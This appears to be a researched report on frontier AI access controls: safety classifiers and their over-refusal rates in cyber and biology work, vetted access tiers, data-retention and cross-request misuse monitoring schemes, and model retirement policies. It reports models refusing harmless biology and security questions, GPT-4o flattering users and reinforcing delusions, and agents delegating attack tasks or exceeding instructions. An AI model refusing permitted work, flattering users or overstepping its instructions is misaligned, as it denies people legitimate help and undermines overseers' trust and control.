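In most of its apps, Anthropic sends requests flagged on Fable 5.2 to Opus 4.8 if they concern cybersecurity and to Opus 5 if they concern biology. Companies that use the API have to set up this fallback themselves, or Anthropic blocks the flagged requests. OpenAI may block a request, slow it down or send it to another model, and the model may also refuse on its own.

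Anthropic reported the launch average of under 5% of Fable 5 sessions. Rob T. Lee, head of research at SANS Institute, a security training organization, told CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine work on incident response and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. One person's early tests can't establish how often this happens in security work.

In July Anthropic predicted, based on its own tests, that the cyber classifiers on Opus 5 would intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. The figure compares two models with different rules, so it does not mean that Fable 5 had improved.

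Anthropic told users of Claude Code, its coding tool, to expect about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5's previous safeguards. In the same announcement, it called this a 60% drop in false positives, which are harmless requests that a classifier wrongly flags. But part of the drop came from a rule change that allowed Fable 5.1 to look for software flaws, so the drop alone doesn't show that the classifier got better at telling defenders from attackers.

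Anthropic chose to block almost everything in biology at first. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while the classifier improved. The company knew the block would frustrate biologists, but it judged misuse could be catastrophic. Harmful and useful work can also look much alike. The blood pressure drug captopril, for example, came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

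By August Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's rules with expert advice and retrained it on new examples. In the company's tests, Fable 5's biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The 85% figure for Opus 5 is a separate measurement. The later Fable 5.1 announcement described the improvement more narrowly, as 85% fewer interventions on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Patients asking about lab results benefited most. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered fallbacks, so Anthropic said Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

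All of those figures come from Anthropic. *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), from the biosecurity organization SecureBio, provides an outside check using 542 prompts written by specialists with PhD-level expertise. SecureBio sorts the prompts into those a model should not answer except perhaps under tight restrictions, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and harmless or borderline ones it should answer for everyone. On 29 October, Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the harmless and borderline prompts. A week later it answered 56.7%, while still refusing about 99% of the hazardous ones.

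So Anthropic had made the model considerably more useful without any obvious loss of protection, at least on these prompts. The model had been refusing most of the questions that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask. Grok 4.7, a competing model, answered nearly all of those questions, but by early November it refused only about 80% of the hazardous prompts. SecureBio traced the changes in both models to the systems that screen requests.

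In September, bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) described one of those refusals. Several models were asked to research a method for removing human cells from clinical samples before genetic analysis. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but Opus 5 answered, as did the open-weight models, which anyone can download. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answers 85% and Opus 5's answer 75%. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test covered only one question, but it shows how a refusal can inconvenience a researcher without keeping the information from anyone.

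Users can't work around a restriction they don't know about. Anthropic estimated that Fable 5's hidden safeguard against helping rival AI developers would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The company later apologized and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the new classifiers.

### Does vetting favour large organizations?

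Large organizations had a clear advantage. Members of Project Glasswing moved into Specialized Access without new approval for current models, while newcomers to that tier face an in-depth review with the US government. OpenAI also asks whether an applicant can strengthen the wider security ecosystem, which favours companies with many clients. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* reported in August that OpenAI was letting firms such as Accenture, IBM and CrowdStrike build its models into security products and services, while many defenders were struggling with refusals.

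The developers have since made the lower tiers much easier to enter. Individuals with an ordinary paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, which includes the Mythos models that Anthropic offered only to selected organizations in April. A small testing firm without accreditation can apply for Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, publishes information about its services, has at least two certified testers and can document recent work. Anthropic's requirements at this level favour established security teams more than large ones, though background checks and company-controlled devices are a heavier burden for a firm of five people than for a bank.

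Anthropic has also tried to share the results of its strongest models without giving customers direct access to them. In August, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could have Mythos 5 scan their code for flaws and suggest patches. The company argued that a user who receives only a patch can do little to steer the model towards an attack. It also promised $35 million in credits to help secure open-source software, which volunteers often maintain with few resources. Sharing only the results is probably the better way to protect people who will never hire a team of testers, but it limits them to the uses that Anthropic or a security vendor has chosen to build.

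Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions, but a scientist who has one still needs verification before Anthropic lifts the biology classifiers.

The complaint is strongest for people who do advanced offensive research on their own. A bug bounty hunter may need to build a working exploit to show that a flaw is serious, but neither company lets individuals apply for the tier that covers exploit development. The developers have a plausible reason, since an organization can supervise its staff, control their devices and name someone responsible for them. But an independent researcher with a long public record of reporting flaws may be a safer user than a new employee at an approved firm. Anthropic already accepts a recent CVE credit as evidence from a company, and could give it some weight from an individual.

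## What happened to customers who had been promised that no data would be kept?

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it did not extend zero data retention to either model. Companies that had already agreed to zero retention terms had to accept 30-day retention, on every platform, or go without the new models. Security teams and biologists, by contrast, can read the conditions of a restricted tier before they apply.

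Anthropic kept to the literal terms of its promise, because it continued to apply zero data retention (ZDR) to every older model. It also excludes some products from ZDR, such as beta products and its Claude for Work apps, unless it has agreed otherwise with the customer. The new exception depended on the model instead, and a company that had arranged ZDR for its whole API account could reasonably have expected it to cover the next Claude model.

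The rule affected only customers with zero data retention (ZDR), the organizations that had taken the most care over their data. It made no difference to consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept, or to business customers who had never had ZDR.

### Why Anthropic wanted the data

Under zero data retention, Anthropic's safety systems check each request separately and then discard it, so they can miss repeated jailbreak attempts or an attacker who splits a job into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion campaigns, which its classifiers can detect only by comparing many requests. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a case from the company's September threat report in which an AI agent took part in an operation against roughly 50 organizations. The agent handed attack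 tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Misuse can come from the account of a customer that seems unlikely to attack anyone, such as a bank with a negotiated contract. Anthropic says that some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from enterprise customers. Detecting a thief who uses a bank's account means noticing a change in how the account is used, which takes a record of earlier use. An AI agent may also exceed its instructions, for instance by exploiting a flaw to get into a database it was never meant to open.

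This is a good argument for keeping a record, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has to be the one to keep it. Anthropic's help article and September announcement also contain no figures for how many attacks the retained data has helped catch.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read a retained conversation. Automated systems scan the data, and if they flag something, a small set of approved reviewers may look at it. Each time they do, the access is recorded in a log they can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible organizations can add their own encryption keys and get a log of who has had access.

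These controls make casual snooping unlikely, but an outside company still holds the customer's text, and its staff may read that text if the company's own software flags it.

### What customers had to change

An organization with ZDR that sent a request to Fable 5 through Anthropic's API got back an error message telling it to turn on data retention. What it had to do next depended on the platform:

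| Where the customer used Claude | What it had to do | Who holds the retained data |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own API | Turn on retention for a workspace | Anthropic |
| Claude Platform on AWS | The same | Anthropic |
| Amazon Bedrock | Turn on retention in Amazon's settings | Amazon |
| Google Cloud's Agent Platform | Turn on retention in Google's settings | Google |
| Microsoft Foundry | Create a separate Azure subscription | Anthropic |
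| Claude Code on an Enterprise plan with ZDR | Change the organization's setting, or set up a separate test organization | Anthropic |
| Claude's chat app on an Enterprise plan | Nothing, because Anthropic already kept this data | Anthropic |

A workspace is a division of a customer's account with its own settings. Anthropic says a customer can turn on data retention in one workspace and keep zero data retention (ZDR) in the others, but an administrator must first accept extra terms. It also says the default workspace always follows the organization's setting.

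A bank could therefore use Fable 5 for code that contained no client data and keep client files on an Opus model. This was probably a workable compromise for many companies. But it meant they could not use the strongest model for confidential work, and it relied on employees and software always choosing the right workspace.

### Who objected, and why

CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that financial institutions, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. That is too strong as a general statement, because the GDPR doesn't forbid every 30-day log. It requires a company to have a reason for storing personal data and to limit how long it does so.

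HIPAA, the American health privacy law, doesn't require zero data retention either. Anthropic offers a separate arrangement for organizations that handle patients' records, based on encryption, access controls and audit logs, and tells them they don't need zero data retention as well. A hospital could still be unable to use Covered Models, because only some configurations under that arrangement support them.

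Customers' contracts and internal rules explain the resistance better. Anthropic reports customers saying that a company that lets another vendor hold its data may have to notify all of its own customers, update their contracts, and meet internal requirements for storing and auditing the data. Snowflake, which stores and analyses data for other businesses, said that it promises every customer confidentiality and that it was hard to offer frontier models under the strictest data guarantees.

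Human review was a separate problem, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or drug safety reports. Banks and law firms have their own staff who are trained and cleared to see such material, and an approved reviewer at Anthropic isn't one of them, however careful Anthropic may be.

In an August risk report, Anthropic predicted that its rule requiring data logs would be "unpopular" and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic has said that many customers found the rule difficult, but it has not said how many refused the new models.

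### Two ways to monitor without holding the data

OpenAI did not follow. On 19 August, a week after the risk report, it previewed a system called Private Safety Processing (PSP). Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September. Both companies' software looks for patterns across many requests, while the customer keeps the text. The table compares the ZDR versions of the two systems with the June rule:

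| | Anthropic's June rule | OpenAI's PSP | Anthropic's EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text sits | With Anthropic or its cloud partner | In storage the customer controls | In the customer's own cloud account |
| Who holds the encryption keys | The provider, unless an eligible customer adds its own | The customer | The customer |
| Whether the developer's staff can read flagged text | Yes, approved reviewers | No, unless the customer shares it | No |
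| Who gets the alert | Anthropic | The customer in full; OpenAI gets its category and severity | The customer |
| Who investigates | Anthropic | The customer, though OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer |

OpenAI agreed with Anthropic about the danger. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of a person who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one. Neither conversation is necessarily alarming on its own. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) noted that "some recent frontier-model deployments", presumably Anthropic's, had required customers to let the provider keep sensitive content.

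Suppose a customer's account produced Houze's two conversations. PSP would handle them like this:

1. The customer's storage keeps both conversations.
2. OpenAI's automated systems examine them together and recognize a possible cyberattack.
3. The customer gets a full alert. OpenAI gets a signal with only the type of activity and how serious it appears to be.
4. OpenAI uses the signal to decide whether to take action against the account.
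5. The customer looks up the conversations in its own records. If the work was legitimate, it can appeal, and can choose to show OpenAI the relevant text.

OpenAI was also developing a version for customers who don't want to run the storage themselves. OpenAI would keep the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Both versions have an exception for images that may show child sexual abuse. American law requires OpenAI to report these, so it keeps flagged images for manual review, as it already did under zero data retention (ZDR).

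The system has to read the text to analyse it, even if no employee can. Customers must therefore trust that the software sends out only a category and a severity. OpenAI did not explain in August how it would guarantee this, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted that the technical detail was not public. OpenAI promised a white paper in September, and its documentation now refers customers to one.

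Appeals could also be difficult. A hired penetration tester's activity may well be assigned the same category and severity as a criminal's, so OpenAI would need the text to tell them apart. A law firm that isn't allowed to share the text would have little evidence to support its appeal.

Anthropic worked on EFS with more than 100 customers, including a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every US bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. It also consulted the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, whose members include the security chiefs of Goldman Sachs, Citi and other large banks. Wells Fargo, one of the banks involved, said it keeps custody of its data while Anthropic "operates the detection".

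With EFS, automated systems analyse a rolling window of the customer's traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs that somebody has stolen the customer's credentials. If they find a pattern, they create what Anthropic calls a Safety Case (unrelated to the safety cases in which developers argue that a model is safe to release). It contains no prompts or answers, according to Pogorelec, and the customer can feed it into its security team's existing alert software. Once the conversations have moved to the customer's storage, neither Anthropic nor the cloud partner keeps a copy.

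Customers now have to staff the alert queue themselves, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Anthropic charges nothing for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the cloud company bills the customer for storing, reading and transferring the data. Large banks already have teams that watch for insider threats, so they can probably take on this extra work. A small medical practice would find it harder.

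The two systems differ most when the customer is the attacker. OpenAI learns that something is wrong and can act, whereas Anthropic sends the alert to the customer, who already knows about the attack. This matters less if the main danger is stolen credentials or a misbehaving agent, because the customer then wants to stop the problem as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic also decides who is eligible, and its classifiers still check each request as it arrives. But when it announced EFS, Anthropic did not explain what it would do if a customer ignored a serious alert, or how often it expected alerts to be false.

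### The position in December 2026

EFS reached public beta in late November. *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 23 November that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and answers on their own servers. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform and on Amazon's and Google's clouds, but it is not yet available on Microsoft Foundry. Where Amazon or Google runs the Claude service, that company also operates the safeguards, and the data stays in its environment.

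The beta is public, but customers must request access. Anthropic decides which organizations are eligible, and according to its request form, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, filling in the form does not guarantee access.

Customers who get EFS may also lose some features. In September, Anthropic said that none of the new controls would change the model's behaviour, price or rate limits. But according to its documentation, the API rejects new batches (large sets of requests submitted together, with results collected later) from customers who have ZDR through EFS. Batches never qualified for ZDR, because Anthropic has to store them, but customers used to be able to choose to use them anyway. A customer that uses its own encryption key with a Covered Model also loses structured outputs, which make the model answer in a fixed format that other software can read.

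By 4 December, Anthropic's documentation called the original arrangement "Legacy ZDR" and the new one "EFS ZDR". Under the old arrangement, Anthropic discards the text, and no copy exists unless the customer makes one. Under the new one, according to the documentation, "not stored" means that Anthropic doesn't store the text. The customer must store it, because the monitoring depends on it. The Stack noticed this in September, when some headlines suggested that Anthropic had dropped the requirement. The change is small for a bank that logs everything anyway, but a law firm that wanted no record at all would have a copy on its own servers that a hacker could steal or a court could demand.

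As a bridge to EFS, Anthropic offers some customers ordinary ZDR on Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2. It announced this on 1 September for the first two models and later added the third. Anthropic sets these conditions:

- The customer must be eligible. Anthropic or the cloud partner contacts eligible organizations, and others can ask to be considered.
- The customer may use the models this way only for its own internal business applications. A company that sells a product built on Claude needs separate terms with Anthropic before it can pass the option on to its clients.
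- Anthropic's usage policy, classifiers and enforcement systems still apply.
- The arrangement is for a limited time, and Anthropic "may modify or withdraw" it, including in response to misuse.

A customer should therefore not rely on this arrangement alone when promising its own clients zero retention on Fable 5.2. If Anthropic withdrew the arrangement, the customer would have to move to EFS, accept 30-day retention or stop using the model.

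Anthropic also requires data retention from everyone enrolled in its Cyber Verification Program, unless the organization already has an exemption for Fable or Mythos models. On Amazon Bedrock, the program requires EFS. A bank can use Opus 5.5 with zero data retention as an ordinary customer, but if its security team wants looser cyber safeguards on the same model, the bank may have to give up zero data retention for that work.

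OpenAI now offers PSP as one option for customers it has approved for ZDR. To use it, they have to set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. OpenAI still offers ordinary ZDR, also subject to approval.

### What customers and competition changed

Anthropic announced a way for customers to avoid its 30-day retention requirement twelve weeks after imposing it. It had strong commercial reasons to do so. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* pointed out that the company earns most of its revenue from businesses and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

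Customers probably influenced the design of EFS more than OpenAI did. Anthropic could hardly have consulted more than 100 companies in the 13 days between the two announcements, so it must have started before OpenAI showed its system. OpenAI may still have influenced the timing, because Anthropic announced EFS months before most customers could use it and just after OpenAI had told the same customers that they could keep ZDR.

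In August, Anthropic called 30-day retention "essential" for detecting sophisticated attacks that span several requests. Less than three weeks later, it agreed to a temporary arrangement that let some customers use the same models without retention, and with no substitute until EFS was ready. Anthropic may have judged that these customers posed little risk, which is plausible for a large bank. If so, the original rule was broader than necessary, at least for them.

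The benefits went mainly to large organizations, whose security chiefs helped decide who would hold the data and who could read it. PYMNTS reported that the June policy would still apply to subscribers outside the enterprise plans. A small company with confidential data may have just as good a reason to want zero data retention, but it has less influence over Anthropic and fewer people to answer alerts.

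None of this limited Anthropic's power to designate models. When it designated Fable 5.2, the EFS beta was still two weeks away, so a company that needed ZDR had to rely on a temporary permission or stay with a model Anthropic had not designated, such as Opus 5.5. If Anthropic designates the next Opus, customers will probably be able to use EFS, which is an improvement on June, but they will have no more say in the decision.

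OpenAI has kept a similar power. In August, it presented PSP as a way to "continue to offer ZDR". But in its documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make models ineligible for ZDR for specific customers. It would then keep those customers' text in encrypted logs on its own servers, without human review unless the law required it. Under a second clause, OpenAI staff may read whatever its classifiers flag if the company considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity".

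OpenAI promises to notify affected customers in writing beforehand, but Anthropic doesn't promise to do so when it designates a Covered Model. Anthropic does publish its list of Covered Models, so every customer can see which models the rule applies to. OpenAI can change the terms for a single company without having to tell anyone else.

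## When are older models retired, and how much notice do customers get?

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI promises at least six months for its generally available models, meaning finished models sold to all customers. Both companies usually keep to these minimums, but in October 2026 OpenAI gave only 92 days' notice that it would withdraw GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

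### What the developers promise

Anthropic classifies its models as active, legacy, deprecated or retired. Active models have full support. Legacy models get no more updates, and Anthropic may deprecate them later. When it deprecates a model, it recommends a replacement. OpenAI's current page lists only three states (active, deprecated and shutdown), though in August it also used "legacy".

Other companies use these words differently. GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software code, uses "deprecation date" to mean the day a model stops working in its coding assistant, Copilot. A customer used to Anthropic's terms could easily mistake that date for the start of the notice period.

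| Where the customer uses the model | Who sets the date | What the provider promises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on platforms that Anthropic operates, including Microsoft Foundry | Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models |
| OpenAI's API: generally available models | OpenAI | At least six months |
| OpenAI's API: specialized variants and image models | OpenAI | At least three months |
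| OpenAI's API: preview models | OpenAI | Possibly much less, such as two weeks |
| Google's Gemini API | Google | A shutdown date for each model |
| OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | A retirement date, not always with a deprecation period before it |
| Claude on Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | Amazon's own schedule |

OpenAI's specialized variants include chat, Codex and deep research versions of its main models. Its preview models have "preview" in their names, and the company advises against using them for important work unless the customer can switch quickly.

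All of OpenAI's minimums have an exception for "safety or compliance concerns". In August, OpenAI's *Deprecations* also said the company would give as much notice as it reasonably could in such cases, but that sentence was gone by 18 November. Anthropic's page has no such exception to its 60-day promise, but when the US government ordered the company to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it switched them off the same day.

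Anthropic's promise also doesn't cover models that it never released to the public. The company deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026, the day it launched Mythos 5. Almost six months later, it still listed the retirement date as "to be announced". Customers of that model don't know when they will lose access, and they have no guaranteed minimum notice.

Customers on cloud platforms may also have to find out about a retirement for themselves. In late November, Anthropic promised to always email affected customers. By 3 December, it promised an email only to customers with active deployments on its own API. It told everyone on a cloud platform, even one that Anthropic operates, to check the retirement dates and not rely on an email.

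OpenAI emails customers actively using a model it plans to retire. It also lets software look up a model's shutdown date through the API, so a company can set up an automatic warning. Anthropic lets customers export a record of their usage by model and API key, which helps them find forgotten software that still depends on an old model.

### Why one model has several dates

Anthropic's retirement dates apply to its own API, Claude Platform on AWS, Microsoft Foundry and the Claude service that Anthropic manages on Google Cloud. Amazon sets the dates for Bedrock, and Google sets them for the Claude service it manages itself. A company that buys Claude through Amazon therefore has to know whether it uses Claude Platform on AWS or Bedrock. Anthropic refers Bedrock customers to two tables, one for each of Bedrock's interfaces.

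Microsoft also sells OpenAI's models and publishes its own table of retirement dates for them. In a 2025 version of the table's page, Microsoft warned that some models had only a retirement date, with no deprecation period first.

Google retires models differently, by redirecting requests to a newer model. oaoage's *AI モデルの廃止・停止日の一覧（OpenAI・Claude・Gemini）*, a Japanese list of retirement dates compiled from the developers' own pages, gives 1 December 2026 as the last day for Gemini 2.5 Flash. From then on, Google sends requests for that model to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and charges the newer model's price. The customer's software keeps running, but with a model that the customer may never have tested. That is convenient for a hobby project, but a hospital might prefer an error message that would alert it to the change.

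Companies that build products on these models set dates of their own, often with much less notice. GPT-4.1 has three:

| Where customers used GPT-4.1 | Announced | Last day or shutdown | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| GitHub Copilot | 7 May 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 25 days |
| OpenAI's API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

The ChatGPT dates come from OpenAI (2026), which told API customers at the time that nothing was changing for them. The Copilot dates come from GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of GPT-4.1* (2026).

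On 1 September, Copilot also dropped four Claude models: Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic had not yet deprecated any of them, and it still listed Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 as active in December. As the only exception, GitHub (2026) let individual subscribers who had paid for a year keep Sonnet 4.6.

A model can remain available through the API for more than a year after it leaves an app. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, about four months after its release, but will run on the API until 1 April 2027. A company's own software therefore won't necessarily fail soon after an employee loses access to a model in an app. A model that still works in the API may also have already disappeared from the tools the company's programmers use.

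### Notice and working life in practice

A model's working life runs from its release to its retirement. The Claude release dates below come from endoflife.date, a site that tracks when software loses support. For OpenAI's models, the table uses the date in the snapshot's name, which may differ from the release date by a few days or weeks. (Claude Opus 4.5 has 1 November 2025 in its name and came out on 24 November.)

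| Model | Released | Retirement announced | Retirement | Notice | Working life |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 61 days | 365 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 61 days | 427 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 60 days | 424 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 183 days | 491 days |
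| GPT-4.1 | 14 Apr 2025 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | 640 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 92 days | 891 days |

GPT-5 customers got three times as much notice as Opus 4.1 customers, but GPT-5 was available for only four months longer. Both models were about ten months old when their retirement was announced. OpenAI's longer notice gives customers more time to prepare, but not much more time with a model before they have to start preparing.

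Anthropic used to give more notice than it does now. Customers of Claude 2 and Claude Sonnet 3 had 181 days in 2025, and customers of Claude Opus 3 had 189. Later that year, notice fell to 76 days for Sonnet 3.5 and 114 for Sonnet 3.7. Since December 2025, Anthropic has announced six rounds of retirements on its API, each with 60 to 62 days' notice. The minimum notice is now standard, so two months is a reasonable period for customers to plan around.

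Newer Claude models have also had shorter lives. Haiku 3, released in March 2024, lasted 25 months, and Opus 3, from the same month, lasted 22. The 2025 models with retirement dates last about 12 to 14 months. Haiku 4.5 is lasting longer. Anthropic had promised to retire it "not sooner than" 15 October 2026, which set only the earliest possible date. That date passed without an announcement, and the model was still active in December.

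Customers need a replacement model to move to, so the useful part of a notice period can be shorter than the dates suggest. Anthropic released Sonnet 5.5, its recommended replacement for Sonnet 4.5, on 28 September and announced the retirement of Sonnet 4.5 two days later. Customers had nine weeks between the release of the new model and the retirement of the old one. Opus 4.5 customers had four months with their recommended replacement, Opus 5.5, though the formal notice period includes Christmas and New Year.

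The recommended replacement can change during a six-month notice period. In August, OpenAI was telling GPT-5 customers to move to GPT-5.6 Sol, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol had no shutdown date, so customers who had already switched to it did not need to move again yet, but their model was a generation older than the one OpenAI now recommended.

Image models have been retired faster. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT Image 2 to customers whose older image models were about to shut down. On 10 November, it announced that it would retire GPT Image 2 on 10 February 2027, less than ten months after the model became available. OpenAI sometimes offers no replacement. It gave customers six months' notice before closing its video model, Sora 2, and the model's API in September, but it listed no substitute.

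### The dispute over GPT-4o and GPT-4.1

On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 14 January 2027. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) pointed out that this gave customers three months' notice, although the same page committed OpenAI to at least six months for generally available models.

OpenAI adopted the six-month rule fairly recently. An older version of OpenAI's *Deprecations*, whose newest entry is from November 2025, set no minimum notice. It records that OpenAI announced the end of four Codex programming models on 20 March 2023 and shut them down three days later.

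The rule was on the page by 3 August 2026. Digital Matters, whose article gives the facts as of 15 October, found it there a day after the announcement. It was still there on 18 November, when the page also listed the January shutdown date. So OpenAI did not drop the rule before giving shorter notice.

These models don't seem to belong in the three-month class, although OpenAI could try to argue that they do. None of them is a preview, chat, Codex or deep research model. A "mini" model doesn't seem to count as a specialized variant either, because OpenAI gave GPT-5 mini the same 183 days' notice as GPT-5. It also gave 184 days' notice for an earlier snapshot of GPT-4o, from May 2024. On 1 October, less than two weeks before the disputed announcement, it gave GPT-5.1 customers 182 days.

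The exception for safety or compliance is the other possible defence, but OpenAI did not mention safety in the notice. GPT-4o did have a safety problem that critics had discussed for more than a year, which was its tendency to flatter users and agree with them. According to VentureBeat, one critic, Terre, considered the model fundamentally unsafe because it was especially prone to mirroring users' emotions and reinforcing delusions. But OpenAI had kept selling GPT-4o through the API for eight months after removing it from ChatGPT, and flattery doesn't explain why GPT-4.1 had to be retired on the same day.

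OpenAI gave no reason in its notice or on its November page. At least one developer complained publicly in late October that the company had not given the required notice, and had received no reply by mid-November. On 4 December, Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) still listed the shutdown for January. Unless OpenAI had an undisclosed safety or compliance reason, it broke its own policy.

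The short notice may be related to fine-tuning, in which a customer trains a model further on its own examples. OpenAI has been closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in stages since May 2026, and on 6 January 2027 its remaining customers will lose the ability to start new training jobs. Fine-tuned models stop working when the model they were built on is retired, so a company that finished a last job on 6 January would have eight days to use the result. Retiring all four models in January would let OpenAI close almost everything connected with the service at once. This motive is a guess, and it would not fall under the exception anyway.

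Some customers had relied on the rule. In May, a customer asked in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, what would happen to models fine-tuned on GPT-4.1 mini. Another developer replied that GPT-4.1 had no shutdown date yet and that customers would probably get six months' notice. That estimate was reasonable given OpenAI's practice, but it was off by three months.

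The announcement was also unclear about which names would stop working. OpenAI listed dated snapshots such as "gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18", while most website plugins use the short name "gpt-4o-mini", according to Digital Matters, which advised readers to assume the short names would fail on the same day. Anthropic avoided this problem with Opus 4.5 by stating that the retirement includes the name without a date.

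In August, OpenAI's three-month class did not include image models, and those due to shut down in October and December had about six months' notice. On 10 November, OpenAI gave 92 days' notice for GPT Image 2, and by 18 November it had added image models to the class. The available dates don't show whether it changed the rule before or after the GPT Image 2 announcement. The policy doesn't require notice of changes to its own terms, so OpenAI can shorten the minimum by editing the page. A customer who can't migrate in three months should try to negotiate a longer notice period in its contract.

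### Why developers retire models

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. A model has to be loaded on servers to answer requests, and a server that holds an old model isn't available for a new one. In early December Anthropic had 13 active models under 16 names, plus two deprecated models. It had released 12 of the active models since February. At that pace, the list would roughly double in another year if Anthropic never retired anything.

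Cost is a related factor, because a model with few users may leave expensive machines idle for much of the day. When OpenAI announced a group of retirements in September 2025, it described the models as older ones "with declining usage".

OpenAI has also argued that a shorter list of models helps customers. In April 2026 it emailed developers that it was retiring a large group of models to "improve reliability and simplify model selection". In *Deprecation notice*, a 2026 forum thread about the email, one developer called this "simply not a good enough reason" and said it would achieve the opposite. OpenAI can probably run ten models more reliably than thirty. But a company that has spent a year adjusting its software to one model cares most about consistent behaviour, and it has to adjust that software again when the model is retired.

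Developers need staff as well as servers for each model. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, it said retiring models lets it focus on improving the ones most people use, according to The Decoder.

Both companies also mention the launch of "safer and more capable models" when they introduce their retirement pages. Newer models often have better safeguards, so keeping every old model available would give attackers more weak targets. But safety doesn't explain most of the retirement dates, because a developer that thought an old model was dangerous would be unlikely to keep selling it for two to six months after announcing its retirement. Capacity and cost fit the dates better, since Anthropic tends to announce a model's retirement when the model is about a year old, whatever its safety record.

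### What could make retirement easier

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides beyond the trouble of switching. Researchers can no longer compare the retired model with newer ones. The company also mentions risks to safety and to model welfare, which concerns the possibility that AI systems have interests that deserve consideration.

In response, Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models for the long term. It also hopes to make past models publicly available again "at some point". Preservation matters because deletion would be irreversible, and a researcher in 2035 might have good reasons to study Claude Opus 4.1. But it doesn't help a business that loses access to a model this winter. If a regulator asks a bank in 2028 why its software rejected a loan application in 2026, and the model has since been retired, the bank can't run the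 application through it again, even though Anthropic still has the weights. Anthropic has not said when it might reopen old models, which ones it would choose or what access would cost.

OpenAI says developers may "in some cases" be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity, meaning computing power reserved for them. This is why it defines shutdown as the point when a model stops accepting requests "through the standard API". OpenAI tells interested customers to contact its sales team, and it publishes no price or list of eligible models. A large bank can perhaps afford this, but almost certainly not a small company with one old plugin.

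Dedicated capacity also weakens the argument that old models must be retired because they take up servers, since the customer pays for those servers. The developer still has to maintain the model's software and safeguards, and when computing power is scarce it may want the servers for a new release, whatever the customer would pay. Even so, Anthropic could make a similar offer to customers willing to cover the full cost, but its retirement page doesn't include one.

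Customers have occasionally persuaded a developer to bring back a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after many of them objected. Some had said they needed more time to move their work, and they got about six months. OpenAI has also postponed API shutdowns. For example, it moved the end date for codex-mini-latest, a programming model, from 16 January 2026 to 12 February. Objecting is therefore worthwhile, but it is safer to prepare for the published date.

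## What does a forced change of model cost the customer?

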